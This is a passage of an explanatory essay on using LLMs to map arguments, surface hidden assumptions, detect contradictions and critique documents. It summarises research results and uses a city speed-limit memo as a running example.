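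Misclassified statements are more common than invented ones. In the Swiss brochures, GPT-5.4 labelled roughly 30% of claims as premises and a slightly smaller share of premises as claims. These errors do little harm if the links are right. Omissions are more serious because a reader of the map would never see the missing statements. About 61% of the passages that GPT-5.4 set aside as not part of the argument were claims or premises according to a majority of the students.

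LLMs also draw links that the author never made. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a test on debates, where it is possible to check who is arguing with whom. When researchers simply prompted an LLM to find attacks, 17.75% of those it found were between two arguments by the same person. People do sometimes argue against themselves, but the researchers blamed the errors on reliance on similar wording. The share of same-person attacks fell to 7.17% when they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer and accepted a link only if one type was more likely than the alternatives combined.

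Finally, results can change with the format of the input or output. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2024), de Wynter and Yuan asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 to find the arguments in peer reviews of scientific papers and in the replies to them, keeping the task description the same throughout. GPT-3 scored 0.40 when it had to copy out the relevant sentences, and 0.62 when the sentences were numbered and it only had to list the numbers. With the same change, GPT-4 rose from 0.65 to 0.71. On a second task, matching each criticism to its reply, GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it copied out sentences, but 0.10, which is worse than guessing, when it had to answer with a grid of zeros and ones.

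De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models were not reasoning about the arguments at all. That conclusion may be too strong, because filling in a large grid is clerical work, and a person who understood the arguments could also get it wrong. Their result is still a good reason to number the sentences, as in the memo above.

Results on the Swiss brochures suggest that newer models still have a form of this problem. The brochures have the same content in all four languages, divided into the same passages. Yet GPT-5.4 got 34% of links right in French and 49% in Romansh, a language with about 38,000 speakers. SwissBERT's results stayed between 48% and 51%.

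### Building the map together

If an LLM makes this many mistakes, correcting its draft may be no quicker than starting from scratch. Lenz and Bergmann tested this by adding an assistant, running GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, to ArgueMapper, a program for drawing maps. Three computer science students each mapped 15 news articles by hand and then 15 more with the assistant. Two articles contained no argument, which left 88 maps. The students then checked each other's maps for errors.

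With the assistant, the average time fell from five minutes to four per 1,000 characters. Errors rose from 0.79 to 0.90 per 1,000 characters, and most were missing statements and wrong types of link. Since the students always did the manual articles first, practice may account for some of the time saved. At four minutes per 1,000 characters, a forty-page report of 100,000 characters would take nearly seven hours. Better models should reduce this, but not below the time the person needs for reading.

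The students' opinions match the accuracy studies. All three rated the extraction of statements as reliable, but two rated the links as unreliable. They reported circles, groups of boxes with no connection to the rest, and worse links in longer texts. They also wanted the assistant to extract too much rather than too little, because deleting an unwanted box is easier than adding a missing one.

In that study, people corrected maps of other people's writing. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the LLM should map its own users' writing as they write. A teacher or facilitator posts a question, and each participant drafts an answer. One AI agent turns the draft into a personal map of claims and arguments, and another asks questions about gaps in it. When the participant submits the answer, a third agent adds it to a shared map of the issue, groups or merges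 similar claims, and keeps links to the original posts.

Authors are well placed to spot a misreading of their words, and they may need to. In Bhatia and colleagues' example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be confusing, especially large spreadsheets. The map gives "information overload" as the reason, which the student never mentioned. It's a reasonable guess, but on the shared map it would look like the student's own argument. Bhatia and colleagues have published only a design, so nobody knows yet how often participants would correct such a mistake.

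In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers studied the harder task of turning a law into rules for classifying cases. In December 2025, five researchers in AI and law had 75 minutes to build a system that would recognise online fraud from people's complaints. They had the Dutch article on fraud, some posts from a consumer forum, and a program that turned if-then rules into arguments for or against a conclusion. Three worked without an LLM and two used ChatGPT.

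The pair with ChatGPT started faster and felt less overwhelmed. But the article alone was too general for ChatGPT to produce rules that fitted the posts. When the pair gave it the posts as well, its rules fitted little else. The pair eventually wrote the rules themselves from the article. One of them still thought the false start was worthwhile, saying that "by doing this incorrectly really quickly, you learn a lot." The other group got stuck early and recovered by drawing the arguments on paper, which gave them something to point at while they argued.

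The two groups also drew different structures from the same article. The article requires an intention to benefit unlawfully, some deception (such as a false name), and a victim who gives something up as a result. The group without ChatGPT kept these as three separate conditions, while the pair with ChatGPT made deception one of the things that makes a benefit unlawful. This small difference can change the verdict on a case. If someone uses a false name to recover money he is owed, the false name is enough to make the benefit unlawful under the pair's rules, but not under the article. Scheffers judges the structure made without ChatGPT to be closer to the law. The study had five participants, who differed in experience, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the mistake.

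### Checking the memo's map

Suppose that the assistant drafts this map, in which indented statements support the one above:

- The council should extend the limit to all residential streets. (Sentence 4)
  - The limit cut injury crashes in the centre from 50 to 30 a year. (Sentences 2 and 3)

It is short and clear, and every word has some basis in the memo. But the assistant has merged a premise with the conclusion that the memo draws from it, a mistake that Pirozelli and colleagues' system also made occasionally. The police counted crashes. They did not find that the limit was the reason for the fall. With both statements in one box there is no link between them, so someone who suspects the bridge closure has nowhere to put the objection. The correction is to split the box:

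- The council should extend the limit to all residential streets. (Sentence 4)
  - The limit cut injury crashes in the centre by 40%. (Sentence 3)
    - Police recorded 50 injury crashes in the centre in the year before the limit and 30 in its first year. (Sentence 2)

A program can do part of the checking by confirming that every quoted passage appears in the source, that every box is linked, and that no links form a circle. Bąba and Chudziak compared such a program with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 112 correct maps and 404 copies with one fault each. Gemini caught nearly all the faults, but it also flagged 11 of the correct maps as faulty and changed its verdict on 6.2% of them when asked again. The program makes neither mistake and takes about a thousandth of a second. But it would have missed the problem with the merged box above, because the quotations and the shape of the map were correct.

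A person has to do the rest, in two directions. The officer should first go from the map to the memo:

1. Read each box beside its passage, and ask whether the passage says the same thing and no more.
2. If a box draws on two passages, ask whether one is a reason for the other.
3. Read each link as a sentence with "because" in it, and ask whether the memo's author is really making that argument.

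The officer who wrote the memo may accept the merged box too quickly, because it states what the officer believes. A colleague would do this part of the check better.

The checker should then go from the memo to the map, crossing out every sentence that has a box and reading what is left, which here is sentences 1 and 5. Sentence 5, about the street plan, can be left out. Sentence 1, that the city has tried the limit only in its centre, is relevant to whether a result from the centre is a good reason to change residential streets, though it looks like background and an assistant could reasonably leave it out. The memo's author doesn't use it as an objection, so it doesn't belong on the map as part of the memo's argument. The head of transport can add it herself, as an objection to the link between sentences 3 and 4, in a box that she marks as her own.

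## Finding the assumptions an argument leaves unstated

The corrected map of the memo contains only what the officer wrote, which isn't enough to justify the step from one box to the next. Crashes could have fallen from 50 to 30 for reasons unrelated to the speed limit. The officer must be assuming something that rules this out, and the head of transport needs to know what that assumption is before she can judge whether it is true.

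### Why a gap has more than one filler

Suppose for now that the police counts are accurate. Any of these statements would then complete the step from the counts to the conclusion that the limit cut crashes by 40%:

- If crashes fell from 50 to 30, the limit cut them by 40%.
- Without the limit, there would have been about 50 crashes again.
- Nothing except the limit made any difference to the number of crashes.
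- Whenever crashes fall after a city lowers a speed limit, the limit is the whole reason.

Let P be the premise and C the claim. The statement "if P, then C" is the weakest addition that makes C follow from P. If C follows from P and some added statement together, then "if P, then C" follows from the added statement alone. So anyone who accepts one of the other fillers is also committed to the "if" statement, which makes it the safest to attribute to the officer. But it is trivial, because it only repeats that the officer thinks C follows from P.

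A good candidate should pass four tests:

- It should be necessary, so that the step fails if the candidate is false. "Nothing except the limit made any difference" doesn't pass. Better street lighting might have prevented five crashes and a wet winter caused five more, and the limit would still account for the whole fall.
- It should be informative, which rules out the "if" statement.
- It should be plausible to the author. The officer can probably think of a city where crashes fell for some other reason, and so wouldn't accept the rule about every city.
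- It should be open to checking. Nobody can observe the centre without the limit, but the comparison district gives some idea of what would have happened there.

"Without the limit, there would have been about 50 crashes again" passes all four, but sometimes no statement does. If the only statement that completes a step is one the author would reject, the mapper should stop looking for a more charitable wording and record a gap in the argument.

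### Testing candidates with logic

An LLM can propose candidates by the dozen, so researchers have tried to automate the testing as well. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combine an LLM with formal logic (an enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part). Their method has four steps:

1. The LLM, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other. For comparison, it also writes an unhelpful chain that leads away from the claim.
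2. A parser turns each statement into a graph of who does what, and another program turns the graph into a logical formula. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two facts: a tiger walks, and the walking happens in the cage.
3. A program looks for facts in the premises that match the facts in the claim, and treats two as the same if their meanings are similar enough. "Tiger walks" and "tiger moves" have a similarity of 0.85, which is above a cut-off of 0.6. A separate model looks for contradictions, such as walking and sleeping.
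4. A solver works out whether the premises could all be true and the claim false. If they couldn't, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested this on two datasets, one of short arguments and one of the beginnings and endings of very short stories. In the stories, the missing premise explains how the beginning led to the ending. For example, Jane teaches piano, but she spends the morning drinking coffee with a book. The missing premise is that none of her students has a lesson that day. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed. Each setting had 250 cases in which the claim should follow once the right premise is added.

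| Premise added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step from the LLM | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The solver probably depends heavily on whether the premises use similar words to the claim, and an LLM that has just read the claim can easily write premises that do. This could explain why the LLM's premises seem better than the datasets' own. Adding the datasets' correct premises made almost no difference, and in half the stories the solver found that the ending followed from the beginning with nothing added. Matching by similarity also works in both directions, so if a walking tiger counts as moving, a moving tiger counts as walking, even if it is running.

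The solver also tests only whether the claim follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true. The premise "Nothing except the limit made any difference" completes the memo's argument even if the bridge closure prevented a dozen crashes.

In August 2026 Feng and Hunter extended the method to argument maps, in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*. They took 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short texts that experts had mapped. The pairs were split equally between those where one statement supported the other, those where it attacked the other, and those where the two were unrelated. The solver had to work out which relation each pair had. It was right 42.6% of the time with no added premise, about 51% with one and 55.5% with four, while guessing would get 33%. These scores are modest, especially since Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek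 the correct relation before it wrote the premises for the supporting and attacking pairs.

One of their examples also suggests that a longer chain can be less plausible to the argument's author. The premise is that landfills smell, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. With one step, DeepSeek added that odour is a negative environmental impact, which anyone who complains about the smell would probably accept. With more steps, it added that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these pollute the air, and that air pollution harms health. The speaker may have had none of this in mind, even though the longer chains scored better with the solver.

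A mapper may also want to know which of two candidate premises fits better, and a pass-or-fail test is little help if both get the same verdict. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, ran Feng and Hunter's first method on 444 pairs of rival premises from the argument dataset, and 87% of the pairs tied.

Feng and Bikakis replaced the verdict with a score called logical resistance. Their program links facts in the premises to facts in the claim and weights each link by its confidence in that link. It then sets the claim to true and measures how much this increases the conflict among the links. Resistance is this increase, as a share of the maximum, minus the share of the claim that the premises already supported. In their simplest examples, the score is −1 when the premise supports the claim and +1 when the premise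 contradicts it. The program picks the candidate with the lower score.

Since the program may have chosen the wrong links, the full method averages the score over 100 random selections of links. On the argument dataset, this raised accuracy to 51%, from 20% for a version that used only the most confident links. But most of that gain came from breaking ties, which were marked wrong. With half credit for ties, which is what a coin toss would earn on average, accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 54.3%. Across all five tasks, the gain was 3 to 31 percentage points with ties marked wrong, and 0.5 to 6 points with half credit.

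A small language model that read the text and judged which candidate fitted did better than the logical method on every task, and scored 70% on the argument dataset. The logical method does record how it reached each score, which would be valuable if its choices were good.

Even the correct answers are less certain than such scores imply. After a first pass by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two researchers checked 200 pairs from three of the tasks and found both candidates plausible in 25 of them. For now, it makes sense for an LLM to propose several candidates and a person to apply the four tests. The proposals may improve, since *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports that training LLMs on automatically reconstructed arguments made them better at other critical-thinking tasks.

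### Schemes and critical questions

Another way to find assumptions is to ask what kind of argument someone is making and where arguments of that kind usually go wrong. Much everyday reasoning follows familiar patterns, called argument schemes, such as relying on an expert or drawing an analogy. Walton, Reed and Macagno published a catalogue of about sixty schemes in 2008. *TRACE* (2026) explains that each scheme comes with critical questions that test its weak points.

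Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give the example of someone who argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith says it isn't necessary in May. One could ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what Dr Smith's exact words were. Each question points to an assumption, because a person who relies on Dr Smith takes a favourable answer for granted.

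An argument from cause to effect has the form "When A happens, B generally follows. A will happen here. So B will follow here." The memo's step from the centre to the residential streets fits this pattern. When a city lowers its limit to 30 km/h, injury crashes fall. The council would lower the limit on residential streets, so injury crashes would fall there too. There are three usual questions:

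- How strong is the general rule? Lower limits might cut crashes everywhere or only on busy streets.
- Is there enough evidence for the rule? The officer has results from one area after one year.
- Could anything stop the effect in this case? Drivers on narrow residential streets may already stay below 30 km/h, and new signs would then change very little.

None of these covers whether crashes in the centre really fell. That question belongs to the memo's previous step, an argument from correlation to cause. The usual questions for that kind of argument are whether the two things really went together, whether that was a coincidence, and whether something else was responsible. The recommendation is also practical reasoning, from a goal to an action, which raises questions about side effects and alternatives. An assistant that matched the whole memo to a single scheme would miss some of the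 most important questions.

An LLM can choose the scheme and adapt the questions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) examines how AI models justify their answers to moral dilemmas. It uses one LLM to match each argument to one of thirteen schemes, then reword the standard questions to fit the people and actions involved, without adding facts. These schemes suit moral dilemmas and don't include the argument from cause to effect, so a city would need a different shortlist.

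*TRACE* scores arguments partly by the share of applicable questions they answer. This is a reasonable check on thoroughness, but an argument can answer most of the questions and still fail because of one it doesn't.

### How well LLMs write critical questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave 11 LLMs 34 short texts, mostly from debates and online discussions, and asked for three critical questions about each. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57% of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods. Most of the others scored between 50% and 54%. The true figures are probably a little higher, because a question got no credit unless it matched one that people had already judged.

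Many of the questions were formulaic. About half of those from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. In the memo, the officer has already answered "What evidence supports the claim that the limit reduced crashes?" by citing the police count. It would be much more useful to ask "Could the bridge closure explain the fall?"

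Thirteen teams tried to do better on the same texts in a 2025 competition. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.6% of the winners' questions were useful, against 52.9% for the better of two baseline models. The winners had GPT-4o write eight questions for each text, half of them linked to argument schemes, and then pick the best three. Their own paper, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), describes the same two-part design with two small open models, so it is unclear how much of the result depended on GPT-4o.

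Three of the top four teams found that schemes improved their questions, though the winners' questions also became less varied. Another team dropped the schemes after finding that they made its questions rigid. An earlier paper, *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), suggests why it works to mix questions based on schemes with questions that LLMs write without them. Those based on schemes mostly concern the relations between premises, while the LLMs' own questions tend to be about evidence and the meaning of terms.

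Even in the winning system, about a third of the questions were not useful. More seriously, the score doesn't depend on whether the system asked the most important question. Three good questions about what the officer means by "residential" would get full marks even if none mentioned the bridge.

It would help if an LLM could tell which questions were worth asking. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had three models label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and their labels hardly agreed with people's (a kappa of 0.1 or less, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People agreed only moderately with each other (0.54). Yet every team in the competition that used a program to select questions reported an improvement, perhaps because choosing the best of several is easier than judging one alone. The 11 LLMs all date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

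### Stating an assumption or asking about it

An assistant that has found an assumption can say, "This argument assumes that crash reporting did not change." Or it can lead the head of transport to the assumption by asking, "How did the police count crashes in each year?"

Stating an argument's hidden assumptions may help because people often don't look for them but can judge them once they see them. In *Assumption Harvesting*, Cheng describes a seven-hour workshop in Taipei for eight students and young professionals who already used LLMs. In interviews beforehand, none described systematically checking an LLM's answers for hidden assumptions. But when Cheng showed them an answer with a list of its assumptions, they could often pick out the fragile ones, such as a guess about the budget or the audience. Cheng therefore taught them to ask the LLM for its assumptions, decide for themselves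 which didn't fit, and answer the questions that mattered most. This was a pilot with eight volunteers and no control group, so it supports the idea only weakly.

A stated assumption also has exact wording, so the officer can confirm or reject it, a colleague can check it, and the mapper can put it in a box. A question is less exact and may contain an assumption of its own. "Why did the limit work so well?" assumes that the limit worked well, which is what the head of transport needs to examine.

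The reason for an AI to ask people about unstated assumptions is that they may accept a finished list without thinking. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, want LLMs to challenge people's reasoning instead of doing it for them. Their example is a child who wants to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT immediately offered a strategy, without asking the child's age or why they wanted the phone.

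Musi and colleagues then had LLMs play several "parrots" with different roles, such as questioning the user's starting point or suggesting alternatives. When the parrots asked for the child's reasons, the child replied that all their friends had new phones. The parrots pointed out that this might not persuade a parent, and asked whether the old phone lacked anything the child needed for school. Musi and colleagues offer these conversations as illustrations and haven't tested whether they help people reason better.

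Questions can also bring out facts the assistant doesn't know, such as the council's refusal to pay for speed humps, and they don't attribute beliefs to the officer that the officer may not hold.

Neither Cheng nor Musi and colleagues compare the two approaches, so the choice is a matter of judgement. It seems best for the head of transport to spend a few minutes listing assumptions before she sees the assistant's list, for the same reason that she wrote down her first judgement unaided. The assistant should then state factual assumptions, because what matters is that someone checks them. It should ask about value judgements, because a ready-made answer could easily replace her own, particularly if the assistant has adopted the framing in her request.

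### The memo's assumptions

An assistant using the first method might propose, as premises for the step from the police count to the 40% claim, that the police recorded crashes in the same way in both years and that there would have been about 50 crashes again without the limit. It might propose, for the step to the recommendation, that residential streets resemble the centre and that the benefit of extending the limit exceeds the cost. Critical questions lead to the same four assumptions.

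| Assumption | Question that leads to it | Kind | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting did not change | Did the police record crashes in the same way in both years? | Factual | Police recording rules, hospital figures |
| The limit caused the fall | What else could have reduced crashes? | Factual | Comparison district, pages on traffic and the bridge |
| Residential streets resemble the centre | Could anything stop the limit from working there? | Factual, once someone defines "resemble" | Speeds and crashes on residential streets |
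| The benefit exceeds the cost | What would people give up, and is it worth it? | Value judgement that depends on factual estimates | Estimates of crashes prevented, delay and expense, then the decider's own judgement |

The officer does state that the limit cut crashes. This claim is on the list because the memo supports it only with the police count, which isn't enough unless crashes would otherwise have stayed at about 50. That condition is the more precise wording of the assumption, and it should go in a dashed box beside the count on the map.

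"Residential streets resemble the centre" is too vague to check, because they differ in many ways, most of which don't matter. The argument depends on them being alike in whatever made the limit work, which is probably that many people drove well above 30 km/h before it came in. The city can measure speeds on residential streets, but the file contains no such data, so the head of transport now knows to ask for it.

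It would also be too strong to assume that crashes there would fall by 40%. The officer's recommendation could still be right if they fell by 15%, as long as that was worth the cost. Checking whether an assumption is necessary stops the head of transport from rejecting the recommendation over a figure it doesn't depend on.

However, evidence can't fully settle whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose the extension would prevent ten injury crashes a year and add 100,000 hours a year to people's journeys. Leaving other effects aside, it is worthwhile only if preventing one injury crash is worth more than 10,000 hours of delay. An assistant can help to estimate both figures and do the division. But two people who accept every number may still disagree about whether the extension is worthwhile. One may give extra weight to children, who can't choose where they live, and the other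 to bus passengers who already have long journeys.

The recommendation needs at least one judgement of this kind about what matters, because facts about crashes and journey times don't by themselves establish that the council should do anything. If the assistant writes "The benefit exceeds the cost" in a box that looks like the other three, this value judgement will look like another finding. The assistant should leave that box open for the head of transport to fill in with her reasons, since she will have to defend the trade-off to the council, and the council will have to defend it to the residents.

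If she decides that preventing one crash is worth 10,000 hours, the assistant can still ask whether speed humps would have taken fewer hours per crash prevented, and whether she wants to propose them to the council again.

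## Finding contradictions and weak inferences

Even with its assumptions written in, the map can contain faults, and so can the file behind it. Four kinds are worth separating, because each needs a different response:

- Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true. According to one page in the file, traffic volume did not change. According to another, a bridge closure removed a fifth of through traffic.
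- A larger set of statements can be inconsistent even though every pair in it is consistent. Suppose the file claimed that either the limit or the bridge closure reduced crashes, that the limit didn't, and that the closure didn't. Any two of these could be true, but not all three.
- A conclusion may not follow from its premises. The police count could be perfectly accurate without the limit being the reason it fell.
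- Figures may seem to conflict only because they measure different things. The police counted crashes, and the hospital counted people it treated.

The last of these is a reader's mistake, and the file itself may be fine. Some researchers use the looser word "inconsistency" for such cases. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), which deals with political statements, treats inconsistency as a spectrum with contradiction at the strong end, so two statements can be inconsistent even if both are true. Police and hospital figures that move differently are inconsistent in this sense. The difference is a reason to ask why they diverge, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

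### Comparing statements in pairs

A simple way to find contradictions is to ask a model whether both statements in each pair can be true, but most of the pairs it flags can be false alarms when contradictions are rare. With n statements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a file with 60 statements has 1,770. If the file has one real contradiction, and the model finds it but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, about 18 of its 19 flags are false.

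*LegalWiz* (2025) tested contradiction detectors on legal documents, some with planted contradictions, and found large differences between them. One detector was a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It caught 81.6% of the contradictions within documents, but only 37.3% of its flags were right. An LLM caught slightly fewer (76.3%), but 74.4% of its flags were right. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common contradictions are, though, so it would be much lower in a file where one pair in 1,770 conflicts.

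Comparing only statements on the same topic would reduce the number of false flags. If the 60 statements fall evenly into six topics, there are 270 pairs to check and about three false flags. But the checker would miss any contradiction between statements on different topics.

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that LLMs had more trouble detecting contradictions within a single document than between two documents. Depending on the model, they were right about contradictions within a single document between 0.6% and 45.6% of the time. Those models are old now, but the result is some reason to divide a document into statements before asking an LLM to check it for contradictions.

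Checking statements in pairs can't find the second kind of fault, however good the model is. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of 3 or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 statements in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is impossible. For example, suppose five committees have only four time slots, and a rule for each pair of committees says they must meet at different times, which makes ten rules. A timetable can satisfy any two of these rules, or even any nine, but not all ten.

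Finding a contradiction sometimes requires checking every statement. For example, a report might record whether each street in a loop has the same speed limit as the next, where every limit is either 30 or 50. A full trip around the loop ends at the limit it started with, so the number of changes must be even. Changing a single "same" to "different" would make a consistent report contradictory, so a checker that skips one entry can't tell whether the report is consistent.

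### Translating statements into logic

A logic solver can handle larger sets. A person or an LLM first translates each statement into a formula, and the solver then searches for a way to make all the formulas true at once. For "A or B", "not A" and "not B", there are four possibilities, since A and B can each be true or false. Each one makes at least one formula false, so the set is inconsistent. If the formulas match the statements, any inconsistency the solver finds proves that the statements can't all be true.

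Getting the formulas right is the hard part. Feng and Hunter's program could treat "moves" as if it meant "walks", and a solver can't detect such a mistake. The solver also needs any missing premises. It would find no conflict between the two traffic pages unless someone added that losing a fifth of through traffic changes the total and that no other traffic replaced it.

QXR, a method from He and colleagues, keeps the solver's way of searching but replaces the formulas with an LLM's judgement. It asks the LLM whether the whole set of statements is consistent. If it isn't, QXR repeatedly splits the set to find a conflicting group that becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. It then deletes a few statements to break every conflict it has found, and starts again. If the LLM's judgements were always right, finding a conflict among three of 60 statements would take a few dozen questions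 instead of 1,770.

He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on sets of 24 to 32 statements, each with two to six planted contradictions. When they asked it directly for the largest consistent subset, it kept only 57% of the statements it should have kept. With QXR it kept 97%. On a second dataset it did slightly better without QXR (98% against 96%), so QXR's extra questions aren't always worthwhile. Every planted contradiction in the first dataset was between just two statements, so the 97% isn't evidence that an LLM can spot contradictions that only arise among three or more statements, which pairwise checks miss.

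Deleting statements would be the wrong way to fix the memo. The head of transport needs to know which traffic page is right, and a file without either page would be consistent but less useful. He et al. warn that consistency does not guarantee truth and that removing statements may suppress valid evidence.

### Working out which arguments stand

Once the map shows which arguments attack which, a program can work out which ones survive. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed the standard method in 1995. It ignores what the arguments are about. Each argument is a point on a graph, and each attack is an arrow from one point to another. Take three arguments from the file:

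- A: The limit reduced crashes in the centre.
- B: The bridge closure took traffic away, which could explain the fall in crashes instead.
- C: Traffic volume did not change.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. The program accepts any argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers have all been rejected. It rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Here it accepts C, which has no attackers, and so rejects B. B was A's only attacker, so the program then accepts A.

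But the two traffic pages contradict each other, so B attacks C as much as C attacks B. With that extra arrow, every argument has an attacker, so the program can't take its first step and all three stay undecided. Dung also defined bolder methods, which look for sets of arguments that don't attack each other and can answer every attack from outside. This graph has two full positions of this kind, A with C and B alone, and gives no reason to prefer either.

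Now suppose an officer discovers that the unchanged traffic figure came from a street far from the bridge. C may still be true, but it no longer attacks B, and as long as B doesn't need to attack C either, the result changes again:

| Attacks on the graph | A (limit worked) | B (bridge closure) | C (traffic unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C on B, B on A | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| B and C on each other, B on A | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
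| B on A only | Falls | Stands | Stands |

Calculating which arguments to accept is simple, but the result depends entirely on which arrows someone has drawn. The calculation doesn't test whether an attack is a good one. An arrow from "The mayor dislikes driving slowly" to A would defeat A just as the bridge closure does. In the last row, A is completely defeated, although B only offers another possible explanation and the limit may also have contributed. Some later versions give each attack a weight, but then somebody has to choose the weights. An assistant can propose arrows and run the calculation, but the head of transport should look at each arrow before she considers the result.

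### Asking for a critique

The third method is to ask an LLM what is wrong with a piece of work. An influential early example was CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and explain each one (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-4 to write critiques that the contractors would rank highly.

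CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each example. It also invented bugs more often. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating many critiques and changing how much their scoring rewarded longer ones, but they did not know which balance was best.

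Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This is encouraging for having an AI propose criticisms and a person filter them, at least when the code is short and the person can read it.

Later systems also filter their own findings. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used one GPT-5 call to list possible mistakes in a research paper and another to remove false positives. Skepthical, which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, uses algebra software to check some of the possible errors it finds, runs code to test numbers, and compares claims with the papers they cite. An assistant could likewise recalculate the memo's 40% from the police figures before questioning them.

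### How many errors LLMs find

The main tests of AI error-finding now use research papers, because they are long and their errors are often clear-cut. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) collected 91 errors that researchers had admitted in 83 of their own papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error.

Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reports a test on 29 mathematical errors from the same collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. However, Google was testing its own product on the kind of error the tool was designed to find, with a more lenient grader than Son and colleagues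 used.

Other researchers plant errors in sound papers, so that they know exactly what a checker should find:

- Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used LLMs to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and let each model name the ten most suspicious passages.
- *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write full reviews, and counted an error as caught if the review listed it as a weakness.
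- Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions at different distances from a paper's main claims.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used psychology papers and compared general models with commercial review tools.

For contradictions in ordinary documents, *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports both hits and false alarms.

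| Study | Checker | What it had to find | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 91 admitted errors | 21% | 94% of flags |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Google's tool | 29 admitted mathematical errors | 90% | No rate given |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 713 planted errors | 39% in ten guesses | Not scored |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5, two stages | 90 planted errors | 60% | 17% of flags, on other papers |
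| *ProReviewer* | Small model trained to write reviews | 115 planted errors | 27% | Not scored |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | Planted contradictions in main claims | Over 70% | Not scored |
| Litvak | Best single system | 100 planted errors | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Skepthical | 177 planted errors in astrophysics | 71% | Under 10% of flags for most systems |
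| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 180 planted errors in machine learning | 81% | Under 10% of flags for most systems |
| *Improved Evidence Extraction* | GPT-4o | Documents that contradict themselves | 79% | 30% of sound documents |

The last column mixes two measures. Most figures are the share of flags that were wrong, which the head of transport can use to estimate how much of her checking time she will waste. The figure for GPT-4o is the share of sound documents that it flagged. The two measures can differ widely. If a checker flags just 1% of sound pairs, 18 of its 19 flags can be wrong, as in the file with 60 statements. Five of the nine studies give no false-alarm figure at all. Without one, a high hit rate means little, because a checker that flags everything also catches every error.

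Detailed instructions help some models more than others. Zubeldia and colleagues tested each model with both a one-sentence request for a referee's report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's hit rate from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%. GPT-5.5 scored about 61% either way. City staff who type "Is anything wrong with this memo?" into a chatbot may therefore miss many problems that the model could find with better instructions.

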